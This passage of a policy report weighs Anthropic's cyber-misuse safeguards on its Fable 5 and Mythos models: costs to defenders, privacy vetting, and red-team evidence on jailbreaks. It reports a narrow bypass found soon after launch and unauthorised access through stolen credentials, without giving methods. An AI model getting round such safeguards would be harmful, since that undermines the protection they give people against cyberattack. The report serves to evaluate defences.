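Defenders lose time in other ways. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Those without a famous name or a contact at the company were presumably at a disadvantage. Even approved defenders lost the model during the June shutdown. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Nolan reports that, according to a member of parliament, British hospitals had also been using Fable 5. Nobody seems to have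 measured how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

Anthropic has tried to offset some of these drawbacks. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. SecurityWeek reports that the fund will pay for repairing flaws and for methods that resist whole classes of attack. This helps people who maintain important software, but not an amateur whose questions the filter keeps blocking.

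The loss of privacy is just as hard to measure. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days and vets people who want fewer restrictions. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a security researcher's blog post, compares this vetting to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Even an honest researcher can't pass such a check while staying anonymous.

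Controls based on nationality would require still more information. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the June order requires companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Anthropic had no such controls and suspended access for all users. To avoid another shutdown, a developer might have to ask hundreds of millions of people for their passports.

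### Whether the safeguards work

There is fairly good evidence that Fable 5's filters stop broad bypasses, and weaker evidence that they stop narrow ones. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, from those that unlock a single behaviour. Before the release, it offered outsiders rewards for finding bypasses, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic says that the American government, AISI and private testers also took part in thousands of hours of testing that found none. Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass within two days of the launch.

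These results are compatible, since testers looking for a universal jailbreak may ignore a flaw that exposes nothing dangerous. But attackers have more time than testers and don't report what they find, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually discover a universal jailbreak. Researchers from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the best outside support for the safeguards, but it comes from Anthropic's summary, and the company had just promised the government closer cooperation.

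A filter also can't stop someone who gets into a version of the model without it. Tom's Hardware reports that in April unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to get into the Mythos model, which was restricted to a small number of approved organisations. As Anthropic gives more organisations access to its less restricted models, more people will hold passwords that an attacker could steal.

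Even a perfect filter might prevent little harm, since an attacker may find a substitute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* shows that substitutes existed for what Amazon's researchers had obtained. The restriction had a better chance of making a difference against the long automated attacks that, according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could carry out, at least until open models caught up. Anthropic had described that delay as a chance for defenders to repair their software first. The fairest measure of Project Glasswing would therefore be how many dangerous flaws its members repaired before attackers could find them, rather than how many requests the filters blocked.
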